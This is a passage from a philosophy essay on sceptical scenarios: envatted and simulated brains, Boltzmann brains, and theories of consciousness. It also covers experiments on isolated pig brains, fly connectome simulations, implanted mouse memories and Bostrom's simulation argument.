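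Tracking theories disagree about a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat. If it was grown from human cells, its states evolved to track shapes and colours, so on the evolutionary definition it may experience what you do. If the brain's own normal conditions count instead, its states track parts of the computer, and its experience may differ from yours. A pure sim's states also track things in its world, so it is conscious if a computer can fill the functional role, but perhaps not in the way you are. A Boltzmann brain's states track nothing, so on these theories it has no experience.

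The table shows whether each being has experiences like yours.

| Theory | Recently envatted brain | Lifelong envatted brain | Pure simulation | Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it lasts long enough |
| Functionalism | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the organisation that matters is computational | Yes, if only internal roles count |
| Biological views | Probably | Probably | No | Depends on the process required |
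| IIT | Yes | Yes | Not on an ordinary computer | Yes, briefly |
| Tracking theories | Yes | Depends on what fixes tracking | Conscious at most in a different way, unless tracking a simulated shape counts as tracking a shape | No |

The identity theory is physicalist by definition, Dretske and Tye present their theories as physicalist, and most defenders of biological views are physicalists. Functionalism is compatible with dualism. Chalmers, for example, thinks a system with the right organisation has experience but doubts that experience is physical. Philosophers disagree about how to classify IIT, whose defenders start from the nature of experience rather than from physics.

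*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 52% of those who answered accept or lean towards physicalism about the mind, and 32% accept or lean towards non-physicalism. On consciousness, 33% favour functionalism, 22% dualism, 13% the identity theory and 8% panpsychism, which Summers and Arvan use to argue against pure simulation. The survey didn't offer biological views or IIT as answers. On a separate question about perception, 39% favour representationalism, the family that includes tracking theories, but many representationalists are internalists.

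Philosophers are also divided about machines. In the PhilPapers survey, 39% of respondents included future AI systems among the groups with some conscious members, and 27% rejected them. When asked about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation, 54% said that the person would die and 27% that she would survive. Someone who thinks she would die may still think that the emulation would be conscious, but a different person.

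### Could a simulated brain feel anything?

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doubts that a computer simulation of a brain could be conscious. Chalmers asks us to imagine a perfect simulation of his brain, which includes every process that affects how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith asks how exact the timing would have to be. Even a millisecond's delay in a process is a small functional difference, and he sees no reason to assume that it wouldn't affect experience. He thinks there are only degrees of functional similarity between a brain and a simulation, and no such thing as a perfect functional copy in a different material.

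Timing matters to Godfrey-Smith because of work by Bruno van Swinderen, who studies fly brains. Van Swinderen distinguishes spikes, the brief pulses that pass signals from neuron to neuron, from electrical oscillations across large areas of the brain. These oscillations occur as ions move in and out of cells without setting off a spike. They make spikes more or less likely, and the spikes affect them in turn. A neuron that fires slightly later contributes to the activity of a different group of neurons. Godfrey-Smith bets that felt experience depends on both spikes and oscillations together.

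A computer can represent the brain's oscillations by storing a number for each point in the brain and updating the numbers very quickly. Godfrey-Smith thinks this isn't enough for experience, because representing a process is different from realising it. In his view, the machine would have to contain a version of the process itself, with its parts related in the right way.

He also rejects the best-known argument for substrate independence, in which surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. You would behave as before and still say that you felt fine. It seems incredible that your experience could fade during this process, so the silicon brain at the end is probably conscious. Godfrey-Smith answers that the new parts would not do exactly the same job. Your behaviour would change, at first by perhaps a millisecond in timing or a millimetre in a hand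 movement, so there is no reason to assume that your experience would stay the same.

Chalmers replies that a simulated brain only needs to be humanlike. Neurons are noisy, and any of them could easily have fired a femtosecond later, so a brain can't rely on perfect timing. A simulation needs to be only as precise as the noise allows, and it can simulate the noise too if that matters. He adds that the parts of a computer really do affect one another in patterns of oscillation, so the simulation replicates the structure of the brain's activity rather than just representing it. The argument from silicon neurons doesn't require identical behaviour, only that nothing very odd happens, such as people reporting that their experiences are fading.

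In his rejoinder, *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2024) says he never claimed that the simulation hypothesis requires perfect copies. He was criticizing Chalmers's argument for substrate independence, in which Chalmers writes that a perfect simulation of his own brain and body would behave exactly like him. Godfrey-Smith gives a 10% probability that roughly humanlike experience is possible in a simulation, and a far lower probability that anyone makes simulated beings with such experience in huge numbers.

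Chalmers seems right about timing. Your brain is somewhat noisy, yet you are conscious, and an experience that lasts a millisecond longer is still an experience. But noise has no bearing on the distinction between representing an oscillation and realising one. Even a computer that calculates an oscillation very accurately may do so by working through a list of stored numbers, which is physically quite unlike a field that many neurons produce and respond to at the same time. The two men disagree about whether that difference matters, and neither has an argument that should convince the other.

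Kanai and Ma make the distinction more precise with a small example. A system has two parts, *x* and *y*, each of which is 0 or 1, and receives an input *u*, also 0 or 1. At each step it changes as follows:

*x*(t+1) = *y*(t)

*y*(t+1) = *x*(t) ⊕ *u*(t)

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two terms is 1, and 0 otherwise. An outside observer sees only *x*. Suppose one machine has a memory cell each for *x* and *y* and updates them by these rules, while a second machine is a table that lists the correct output for every possible series of inputs. The two machines always give the same outputs. But if you set *y* to 1 in the first machine, its later states change just as they would in the original system. You can't do this to the table, because no part of it corresponds to *y*. So only the first machine realises the system, although both reproduce its behaviour.

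By this standard, neither a film of a brain nor a table of its responses is conscious, but a simulation that stores and updates a state for each neuron might be, depending on how the hardware works. Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of causal structure, anything that realises a brain's structure shares its consciousness. They admit that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. It is still a reply to the objection that a simulated brain can no more be conscious than simulated water can be wet, because people who make that objection haven't said which structure the simulation lacks. Godfrey-Smith's answer is that it lacks the oscillations themselves, and Kanai and Ma accept that if consciousness depends on electromagnetic fields, a digital simulation may not be conscious.

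### Recent arguments about biology

Several of Seth's arguments concern the thought experiment of replacing neurons with silicon substitutes. He repeats Ned Block's objection that it begs the question, because if the material matters, your experience would change during the operation, and you might not notice. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Rosa Cao. Neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and it passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect a neuron from the build-up of harmful metabolic by-products, which suggests that a neuron's signalling is hard to separate from its staying alive. In his draft book *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel concludes that probably only another biological neuron could do everything a neuron does.

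These are good objections to putting silicon parts into a living brain. They are weaker against a complete simulation, which can calculate where nitric oxide would go instead of handling the real gas. Seth suspects that this would be unmanageable too, but even if he is right, it doesn't follow that a simulation would feel nothing if somebody built it.

Chalmers hopes that surgeons will eventually provide evidence by replacing neurons in real patients. Reports of fading experience would count against his view, but reports of no change would be weaker support than he hopes. As Schwitzgebel points out, parts that do the same job will produce the same reports whether or not the patient is still conscious.

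A defender of a biological view can also name the level at which she thinks consciousness arises. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a summary on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, Block argues in a recent paper that the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations may be necessary for consciousness. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, compare this to photosynthesis. If consciousness depends on molecular events, a digital brain lacks it for the same reason that a simulated chloroplast makes no sugar. Such a view could still allow consciousness in nonliving things. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) classes biological naturalism as a kind of functionalism, because a system made of another material might in principle have the same causal powers as a cell.

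In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), Schwitzgebel separates two claims. The first is that computers will never be able to do some of the things that conscious animals do. The second is that a computer could do all of them, in broad terms, and still feel nothing. Someone who accepts that a complete brain simulation is possible but denies that it is conscious needs the second claim, and Schwitzgebel raises two difficulties for it. First, intelligent aliens probably exist somewhere and probably don't share our biochemistry, and it would be suspicious if only we were conscious. Second, if two beings can learn, plan and talk about themselves equally well but only one is conscious, then consciousness plays a surprisingly small part in psychology.

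The argument about aliens supports the view that conscious beings could be made of different materials, but perhaps not that computers could be conscious. Schwitzgebel concedes in *AI and Consciousness* that all evolved brains might have some feature that silicon chips lack. Simulated brains may therefore never be conscious, but nobody has yet shown which feature they would lack or why consciousness requires it.

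### Saad's external condition

None of this helps against a Boltzmann brain, which has neurons like yours and, for a moment, the same electrical activity. Among the five theories, only tracking theories clearly imply that it feels nothing, which Saad considers an advantage. Some theories in physics predict that almost all brains in your state are Boltzmann brains. If internalism is true, almost all experiences like yours then belong to Boltzmann brains and, by self-locating indifference, you should be nearly certain that you are one. Physicists usually respond by changing the physics, for example by supposing that our universe will decay before such brains outnumber ordinary ones, but Saad proposes changing the theory of consciousness.

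His thesis, which he calls Zombified Brains, is that consciousness has some external physical requirement that no Boltzmann brain meets. If so, any number of Boltzmann brains could exist and none would be a deceived observer. He doesn't think intuition counts against the thesis. We can imagine worlds in which internalism is true and worlds in which it is false, so he concludes we can't settle the matter by reflection.

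He motivates the thesis with a puzzle. Suppose you see a blue triangle while a Boltzmann brain is in exactly your internal state. According to an internalist, it also experiences a blue triangle. But why a blue triangle, and not a red square? We would expect the brain to have some physical connection to blue triangles that it doesn't have to other things. But it isn't seeing one, it doesn't belong to a community whose members are usually in that state when they see one, and it doesn't behave in a way that suits one. We can't appeal to how it would behave if it had a body either, because that would depend on which of many possible ways it was connected to the body. An externalist who thinks that it experiences something else has the same problem. If it experiences nothing, the puzzle disappears, and a tracking theory explains why you do experience a blue triangle.

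The puzzle is a real but not decisive difficulty for internalists. Saad acknowledges some evidence for their view, since similarities among experiences seem to correspond to similarities in brain activity. An internalist could hope to use this internal structure to explain the blue triangle, but the difficulty about shapes, which Pautz concedes, would remain.

Even if no Boltzmann brain is conscious, what Saad calls Boltzmann creatures raise a similar problem. These are whole people, with working bodies and some surroundings, produced by random fluctuations. They are much rarer than Boltzmann brains, but the same physical theories generally predict that they too will outnumber ordinary people. A tracking theorist can say that a creature with only two metres of surroundings tracks nothing and so has no experiences. But some tracking theories imply that a creature is conscious if its surroundings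 are large enough for it to perceive ordinary objects. It would also be badly mistaken about its past and about everything beyond those surroundings.

A tracking theorist can set a stricter requirement for consciousness by defining tracking in evolutionary terms. A conscious creature would then need surroundings that cover the surface of a planet and go back millions of years. Creatures in a region that large might know a good deal about their everyday lives, but their astronomy would be unreliable. If you thought you were probably one of them, you could no longer trust the astronomical evidence for the physics that predicts them.

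Saad therefore proposes a more radical theory, K-max interpretationism, on which your experience depends on the physical state of the entire universe. On this theory, the correct way of assigning experiences to physical states is the one that best combines simplicity with the amount of knowledge it gives to conscious beings. In a universe full of Boltzmann brains, an internalist assignment does badly because it makes almost every observer deluded. Even the few ordinary observers lose knowledge because they are right only by luck, like someone who happens to look at the only real barn in a district full of fake ones. An assignment does better if it restricts consciousness to creatures that evolved in very large regions, where most of what they believe about the stars is also true. Boltzmann brains and the creatures in smaller regions then have no experiences.

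One objection is that it seems strange for your headache to depend on distant galaxies. Saad replies that physicists already accept laws that apply to the whole state of the universe, and that nobody has explained why laws about experience should be different. He takes another objection more seriously. Countless possible principles might link matter to experience, and most of them would allow deluded Boltzmann observers, so we need to explain why ours is one of the few that don't. He can't answer that there are many universes with different principles, because most observers would then live in universes where Boltzmann brains are conscious. He suggests that there might be a designer, or a higher law that favours worlds with some kind of value.

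Physicalists can accept the theory, because Saad allows that having an experience might be the same thing as being in a state to which the best assignment gives that experience. Few of them will want to accept the designer. He reasonably argues that several physical solutions also need fine-tuning, but his own theory has little support beyond the fact that it solves the problem. It is better evidence that physicalists can consistently deny that Boltzmann brains are conscious than that they should.

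### The inference from your own consciousness

Suppose that Saad is right. You can then argue as follows.

1. I am conscious.
2. No Boltzmann brain is conscious.
3. So I am not a Boltzmann brain.

Identity theorists and most defenders of biological views can make the same argument with "pure sim" in place of "Boltzmann brain". Nobody can use it against recent envatment, because all five theories allow a recently envatted brain to be conscious.

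The argument is valid and few people doubt premise 1, but it is harder to see how you could know premise 2. If you could know by reflection alone that consciousness requires the right surroundings, you could prove the same way that you have such surroundings. That seems too easy, as it did with Putnam's argument, and Saad himself denies that reflection can settle the matter. The support for premise 2 has to come from neuroscience, evolutionary biology or cosmology. These all depend on knowledge of the external world, so you can't use them against a sceptic who has asked you to set that knowledge aside.

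A different opponent might accept our scientific picture of the world and argue that it predicts huge numbers of Boltzmann brains. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes asking what our present picture implies about our situation from asking what we could still know if we gave that picture up. An opponent who relies on cosmology can't object when you rely on neuroscience, so the inference is a fair reply if the neuroscience supports premise 2.

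Even neuroscience is weaker evidence against pure simulation than it seems. Suppose that simulated brains can be conscious and that yours is one of them. Researchers in your world record from simulated flies and find oscillations that go with attention. They conclude that consciousness requires oscillations in living cells, that computers don't have these, and that they are therefore not in a computer. Their conclusion is false, though they reasoned as carefully as people in our world who rely on van Swinderen's work. Like the envatted neuroscientist's results, their recordings are equally probable whether or not they are in a simulation.

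Premise 2 can still lower your credence that you are simulated, even if you aren't certain of it. Suppose that, before taking your consciousness into account, you give a 50% chance to being simulated, and that you share Godfrey-Smith's 10% credence that simulated brains can have humanlike experiences. If you are an ordinary human, you are certain to be conscious, but if you are simulated, the probability that you are conscious is only 10%. The likelihood ratio is therefore ten to one against simulation, and your credence that you are simulated falls from 50% to about 9%. Someone who gives simulated consciousness 90% would end up at about 47%, so the size of the drop depends almost entirely on how likely you think substrate independence is.

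An unconscious duplicate might still reason in the same way as you. If a Boltzmann brain in your state lasted for a few seconds, its neurons could go through the same changes as yours do when you think "I am conscious, so I am not a Boltzmann brain". Godfrey-Smith makes a similar objection to another reply to Boltzmann brains. He says that if such brains are likely, then many minds are going through the same thoughts and getting them wrong.

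Saad can answer that these duplicates are not conscious. If a tracking theory also explains what thoughts are about, a duplicate's states aren't about anything, so it doesn't even have a false belief that it is conscious. Even if it does have that belief, it doesn't follow that you can't tell the difference, just as you can tell that you are awake although a patient under a general anaesthetic can't tell that she is unconscious.

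This answer assumes that your evidence includes the experience itself. If so, a Boltzmann brain that feels nothing doesn't have your evidence, and you can rule out being one. But perhaps your evidence is only that your brain produces the judgement "I am conscious". A Boltzmann brain in your state produces the same judgement, so the likelihood ratio is one and the judgement doesn't help you rule out being such a brain.

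Most people would say that their evidence includes their experience, and this is hard to doubt when you are in pain. But on an externalist's view, your brain would produce the judgement that you are conscious even without the surroundings or history that consciousness requires. The sceptic can therefore ask her why she is so sure of premise 1, if it is partly about the world outside her head. An internalist doesn't have this problem, because she thinks that any brain in exactly your state is conscious. For the same reason, she has to give up premise 2 for a Boltzmann brain that lasts long enough to share that state.

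## Experiments on isolated brains, simulated brains and implanted memories

Nobody has kept a human brain alive in a vat or simulated one in full, so no experiment tests these scenarios directly. But surgeons have disconnected large parts of living human brains, programmers have run simulations built from the wiring of a fly's brain, and neuroscientists have given mice memories of things that never happened to them. This work suggests which parts of the scenarios are possible and how hard they would be to produce.

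### Experience without the usual input

A dreamer can seem to walk through a city while she lies in a dark room with her eyes shut, so a brain can produce the experience of a scene without sensory input from one. But a sleeping brain doesn't always do so. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, cite two studies of people woken from non-REM sleep, the phase that includes deep sleep. In these studies, 45% and 34% of the reports described a dream, while 22% and 28% described no experience. In the rest, the sleepers thought they had been dreaming but couldn't say of what. In the deepest stage, a large survey found no experience about 70% of the time.

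Electrical stimulation can also produce experiences. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield applied weak currents to the cortex of awake epilepsy patients to find out which tissue he could safely remove. In 1963 he and Phanor Perot reported that 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes he had stimulated heard voices or music, or saw scenes, some of which they recognised. A single pulse from an electrode on the visual cortex makes a person see a spot of light. Michael Beauchamp and colleagues (2020) stimulated several such electrodes in quick succession to trace the shapes of letters, which both sighted and blind people could recognise. This is a very crude version of the vat scenario, in which the computer would have to produce the experience of a whole street rather than one glowing letter.

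Dreamers and Penfield's patients had brains that developed in bodies, and they had seen streets and heard music before. Their cases therefore support the view that a recently envatted brain could have experiences, but give much less support for the same view about a brain that has never had a body.

Hemispherotomy, a surgical treatment for severe childhood epilepsy, comes closer to a brain in a vat. The surgeon cuts the connections between one hemisphere, or a large part of it, and the rest of the brain, but leaves the disconnected cortex in the skull with its blood supply. The child recovers and relies on the other hemisphere. The isolated cortex receives no sensory input, except sometimes smell, and can't control the body, so it can't report any experience it might have. Two brain-scanning studies found that activity in its regions still rose and fell together in the usual networks. One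 of the teams suggested that the cortex might be an "island of awareness" with something like dreams. But these networks can also persist in comas and under anaesthesia.

Colombo and colleagues compared electrical recordings from ten awake children before the operation and between 7 and 35 months after it. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and only the rear part of a hemisphere in the other three. After surgery, large slow waves of less than two cycles per second appeared over the isolated cortex. The team also measured how steeply the signal's power falls from low to high frequencies, because the fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. It became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the isolated cortex was between the second and third of the three stages of non-REM sleep, while the connected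 side stayed in the waking range.

The team cautiously concludes that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. Slow waves don't prove this, because people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be conscious despite them, people sometimes dream in deep sleep, and scalp electrodes could miss a small region that is awake. The cortex was also diseased before it was disconnected.

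The connected hemisphere also lost contact with the other hemisphere, but it didn't slow down significantly. The slow waves therefore probably come from losing the signals that the thalamus and brainstem send up to the cortex, which help keep it awake. If so, someone who wanted to envat only a cortex would have to imitate those signals as well as sights and sounds, whereas in a vat that held the whole brain, the brainstem could supply them. The study doesn't count against phenomenal internalism, because the isolated cortex was in a very different state from yours. But it does suggest that a brain cut off from its surroundings will not stay in your state without a lot of help.

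Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues (2019) worked on keeping whole brains alive outside the body, using brains from pigs that had been dead for four hours. According to *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology*, they connected the arteries of each brain to a machine that combined a pump, a gas supply and a kind of dialysis. The pump imitated a heartbeat and circulated a cell-free blood substitute containing haemoglobin and drugs that protect cells.

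The machine ran for six hours. According to *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, it restored the neurons' metabolism, circulation through the small blood vessels and those vessels' responses, and it reduced cell death. In tissue samples, the team found a small number of neurons that could still pass signals across synapses. But the brains showed no global electrical activity, and *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* takes this to rule out any recovery of consciousness. This doesn't show that such a brain could never wake up, because the blood substitute also contained a drug that reduces neural firing.

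Later work has tried to preserve more of the brain's function. *Maintenance of pig brain function under extracorporeal pulsatile circulatory control (EPCC)* (Shariff, Dobariya and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine that takes over the circulation to a pig's brain. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* reports that, in isolated brains supplied with whole blood, including a liver in the circuit helped to protect electrical activity in the cortex. Keeping a brain working in a vat might therefore require a liver as well. The philosophical example also requires a computer that gives the brain a world to perceive, and none of these teams tried to do that.

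### Simulated brains

Pure simulation is most advanced for very small animals. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned a fruit fly's connectome, the map of connections between its neurons, into a program with about 127,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team gave every neuron the same electrical properties and adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse.

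When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 runs. They then used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would lift the proboscis when activated, and tested the predictions by using light to activate the same types in live flies. Of the 11 types predicted to lift the proboscis, 10 did, as did only 4 of the other 95.

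That is impressive for such a simple model, but it leaves some things out. Simulated neurons stay silent until something excites them, so the model misses effects that depend on quieting a neuron that is already firing. It also omits neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond. One type of neuron that matters for feeding in live flies has no effect on feeding in the model, probably because these neurons work through such chemicals.

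In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body, which walks to food, stops to groom itself and eats. The Transmitter reports that the company announced it had "uploaded" a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a more limited result, in which a few of the brain's output neurons steer separate programs already trained to walk like a fly. The team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, and what the fly sees has little influence on what it does.

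Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington attached a simulated worm brain to a fly's body and trained the combination to walk, calling it a "digital sphinx". A lifelike walk is therefore poor evidence that a fly's brain is in control. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, makes a similar complaint about a popular video in which a simulated fly seems to play a video game. The creator had trained the fly on one track of the game, and the fly made little use of what it saw.

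In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by not training any part of the model. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the settings from the earlier model, and used two fixed rules to connect the network to a body. They then released it in nine arenas with 32 odour sources, most of them behind walls.

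| Version of the simulated fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Each neuron keeps its number of connections but gets different partners | 18% |
| Same leg movements replayed from a new starting angle, with the senses off | 2% |

The fly's success depended on its actual wiring and on feedback from its senses. But one of the hand-written rules determined which way it turned, by comparing the odour on the left and right. The brain mainly set how attractive the odour was.

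The simulated fly could also learn in a limited way. When the team weakened certain synapses while the fly smelled an odour, it began to avoid that odour, and none of 20 trained flies reached the source. But the training worked almost as well with no odour present. About two thirds of the neurons that should respond selectively to odours were firing all the time, whereas in a real fly only 5 to 10% respond to any one odour. The learning became specific to the odour only after the team cut one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. Minnick and colleagues list electrical synapses, neuromodulation and spontaneous activity among the features their model omits.

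Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on 14,012 graphics processors, and a more detailed simulation of a mouse's cortex with 9 million neurons. But the human-sized simulation does not copy any particular person's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and that people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The images for a whole human brain would fill at least two billion terabytes. So the main obstacle to simulating *you* is finding out how your brain is wired and how its parts behave, and computing power is a smaller one.

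Zanichelli and colleagues also make a distinction much like Kanai and Ma's, calling a model a simulation if it only matches a system's outputs and an emulation if it produces them by the same internal process. A language model trained on your diary might write just as you do. If you asked it about a childhood holiday the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of your brain would have the memory or know that it was missing.

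Matching behaviour doesn't settle whether there is experience, partly because some of the behaviour can be matched without the process that normally produces it, as in the diary model and the digital sphinx. A real emulation would reproduce that process, but theories of consciousness still differ on whether the right process in a computer is enough. Flies add a further difficulty. Mineault is confident that virtual fly brains are not conscious, and he may well be right, but nobody knows for certain whether a living fly is conscious. Even if a perfect emulation shared everything with the original fly, we still wouldn't know whether that included any experience.

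### Memories of events that never happened

Most experiments on implanted memory use fear. A researcher puts a mouse in an unfamiliar cage, lets it explore for a minute or two, then gives its feet an electric shock. *Revolutions in Neuroscience* explains that the mouse freezes when it later returns to the cage, and researchers take this as a sign that it remembers.

Steve Ramirez and colleagues (2013) made mice freeze in a cage where nothing bad had happened to them. In these mice, active neurons produced a protein that let the researchers reactivate those neurons with light. *Neurophotonics Approaches for the Study of Pattern Separation* describes the experiment in three steps.

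1. A mouse explored harmless cage A, and the cells active in its dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, became sensitive to light.
2. In a different cage, B, the researchers shone light on those cells while they gave the mouse a shock.
3. They put the mouse back in cage A, and it froze.

*A cortical cell ensemble in the posterior parietal cortex* describes a later experiment with the same design in another part of the brain. These mice also froze in cage A, but in a third cage they froze no more than the controls. They had apparently learned to fear cage A specifically, rather than just becoming nervous.

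The method works only if the researchers choose the right cells. It fails in CA1, a neighbouring region of the hippocampus, according to *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* gives a likely reason. A visit to a cage labels 40 to 70% of the cells in CA1, and the code there depends on precise timing, so switching on all the labelled cells together probably doesn't resemble any real memory. Another team used a drug to reactivate labelled cells across the whole forebrain for minutes or hours. Their mice froze more than usual only when they were in cage B with the cells for cage A artificially active, as if they had learned to fear a mixture of the two cages.

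Ramirez's mice really had visited cage A and received a shock, so only the connection between the two was false. Gisella Vetere and colleagues (2019) implanted a memory without any such events. They used light to activate the cells in a mouse's nose and smell pathway that respond to one particular odour, while stimulating a brain pathway that carries either reward or punishment. The mice later approached or avoided the real odour, although they had never smelled it before or been rewarded or punished for it. *The Roles of Optogenetics and Technology in Neurobiology* calls a 2019 experiment of this kind the first to create a memory without experience. The mice had no experience of the odour, but the stimulation may have felt like something to them.

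It is hard to say what any of these mice remember. According to *Role of Immediate-Early Genes in Synaptic Plasticity and Neuronal Ensembles*, it is unclear whether artificial activation brings back the same content as natural recall. An animal can also learn an association without remembering any event. In a study described in *Enhance, delete, incept*, sleeping people heard tones paired with pleasant or unpleasant smells. After waking, they sniffed more deeply when they heard the tones that had been paired with pleasant smells, though they had learned this unconsciously. A mouse that freezes in cage A might be recalling a shock there, or it might just feel afraid.

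People can describe what they remember, and researchers can give them false memories without surgery. Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell (1995) gave 24 adults four short accounts of events from their childhoods, supposedly from relatives. Three were true, and the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. About a quarter came to remember the invented event, at least in part. Alan Scoboria and colleagues (2017) applied one standard to reports from 423 people in eight studies of this type. They judged that 30% had formed a false memory and that another 23% had come to accept the event to some degree.

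An implanted fear is much simpler than a lifetime of memories. The researchers added one association to an animal that already had a working memory and knew about cages, and they did it by making the brain learn in roughly its usual way. The people in Loftus's study supplied most of the details themselves, from real knowledge of malls and of their own families. A new brain would have no such memory or knowledge to build on, so someone who wanted to give it your apparent memories would have to write in tens of thousands of episodes that fit together, along with your language, your skills and what you know about the people you remember. Nobody has written even one complete episode into a brain from nothing. The recent-creation hypothesis doesn't require these methods, though, and if physicalism is true, some arrangement of matter would produce the apparent memories. The experiments support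 the modest claim that an apparent memory depends on the present state of the brain, and that this state can exist without the remembered event.

### Can you use these results against a sceptic?

If the published record is genuine, the difficulty of envatment is a strong argument that nobody on Earth has recently envatted you. The best available technology can sustain a pig's brain for some hours and make a person see letters by stimulating their visual cortex. Thorpe's reply to recent envatment depended on this kind of knowledge.

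Using an experiment as evidence against a sceptical hypothesis assumes that the laboratory existed, that its records are accurate and that you remember them correctly. If someone put you in a vat last year and you are reading about Vrselja's pig brain experiment for the first time today, everything you know about it came from the computer. If you have always been in a vat, or are purely simulated, the experiments may be genuine by the standards of your world, but they show only what people can build inside the simulation, not what its makers can build outside it. If the world is five minutes old, Vrselja's experiment never took place, and the article about it came into existence already dated 2019.

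In all these cases you could have the same articles in front of you. As with the envatted neuroscientist's results, the likelihood ratio is one, unless we have reason to expect a deceiver or an accident to produce different articles. Better experiments would not change this, since the scenario could include reports of those too.

The same limit applies to the sceptic. If she cites Ramirez's experiments on mice to make you doubt your memory, she is assuming that those experiments happened, and you can then point out that nobody has ever implanted more than a fragment of memory.

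The difficulty of the work today is a weak reply to an opponent who is talking about what people might build in a thousand years, even if she accepts ordinary science. The fly models went from a feeding reflex to finding food behind a wall in only a few years, and none of their gaps is known to be permanent.

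## Whether most minds like ours would be simulated

Physicalism allows that a brain like yours is floating in a laboratory somewhere, but alone it gives you no reason to think that there are many such brains. A physicalist who also accepts substrate independence thinks that running the right program is enough to produce a mind like yours. Programs are easy to copy, so if people in a thousand years can simulate one human mind, they can probably simulate a great many. Simulated people might then greatly outnumber ordinary ones. If they do, self-locating indifference implies that you are probably simulated. This physicalist therefore has to ask how likely it is that she is simulated, as well as whether it is possible.

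### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known version of this argument in 2003. He calls a civilisation posthuman if it has acquired most of the technology that physical laws and its resources allow. Such a civilisation could run ancestor simulations, which are simulations of the people who lived before it. As Summers and Arvan present the argument, at least one of these claims must be true:

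1. Almost no civilisations like ours become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

Bostrom supports this with a formula for the simulated fraction:

*f* = *pqN* / (*pqN* + 1)

- *f* is the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated.
- *p* is the fraction of civilisations like ours that become posthuman.
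- *q* is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that want to run ancestor simulations.
- *N* is the average number of ancestor simulations that each of these interested civilisations runs.

The formula comes from counting people. Suppose that *H* people live in an average civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Each ancestor simulation contains another *H* people, and there are on average *pqN* simulations per civilisation, so there are *pqNH* simulated people for every *H* ordinary ones. When you divide the number of simulated people by the total, *H* cancels out. The 1 in the formula stands for the original history.

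Suppose that *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.01 and *N* = 1,000,000. Then *pqN* is 1,000 and *f* is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, although only one civilisation in a thousand ever runs a simulation. For ordinary people to make up half of the total, *pqN* would have to fall to 1. With the same *p* and *N*, only one posthuman civilisation in 100,000 would then want to run simulations.

Bostrom assumes substrate independence, at least in the modest form that reproducing a brain's computations in fine detail would be enough for experience. If your credence that simulations are conscious is only 10%, and the example's figures are otherwise right, your credence that you are simulated is 0.1 × 0.999, or about 10%. Multiplying *N* by 0.1 instead would be a mistake, because your doubt is about whether any simulations are conscious. It would reduce *f* only to 0.99, which would be correct if you knew that one simulation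 in ten was conscious.

This calculation counts only conscious beings. Suppose you instead count every humanlike system, conscious or not, and then take into account that you are conscious. This favours your being an ordinary human by ten to one, but simulated systems outnumber ordinary people by a thousand to one, so you would still be about 99% confident that you are simulated. You would also become 99% confident that simulations can be conscious, just because there would be so many more conscious beings if they can. It seems wrong to settle the dispute about neurons and computers in this way, so 10% is the more sensible answer.

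### What might prevent simulated minds

In his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers broadly accepts the argument but finds several faults in the formula. It treats every simulation as including a civilisation's whole history, when many would probably be more local. It also leaves out people with experiences like ours who live after the posthuman stage, and robots with such experiences in the unsimulated world. And the fraction is undefined if there are infinitely many people. Chalmers thinks correcting for local simulations might change the figures by a couple of orders of magnitude. In the example, dividing *pqN* by 100 still leaves *f* at about 0.91.

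His own conclusion is "Either there are sim blockers or we are probably sims". A sim blocker is anything that would stop most humanlike beings from being simulated. Chalmers lists these:

- Intelligent sims are impossible.
- Conscious sims are impossible.
- Sims take too much computer power.
- Nonsims die out before they create sims.
- Nonsims choose not to create sims.
- Simulators avoid creating conscious sims.
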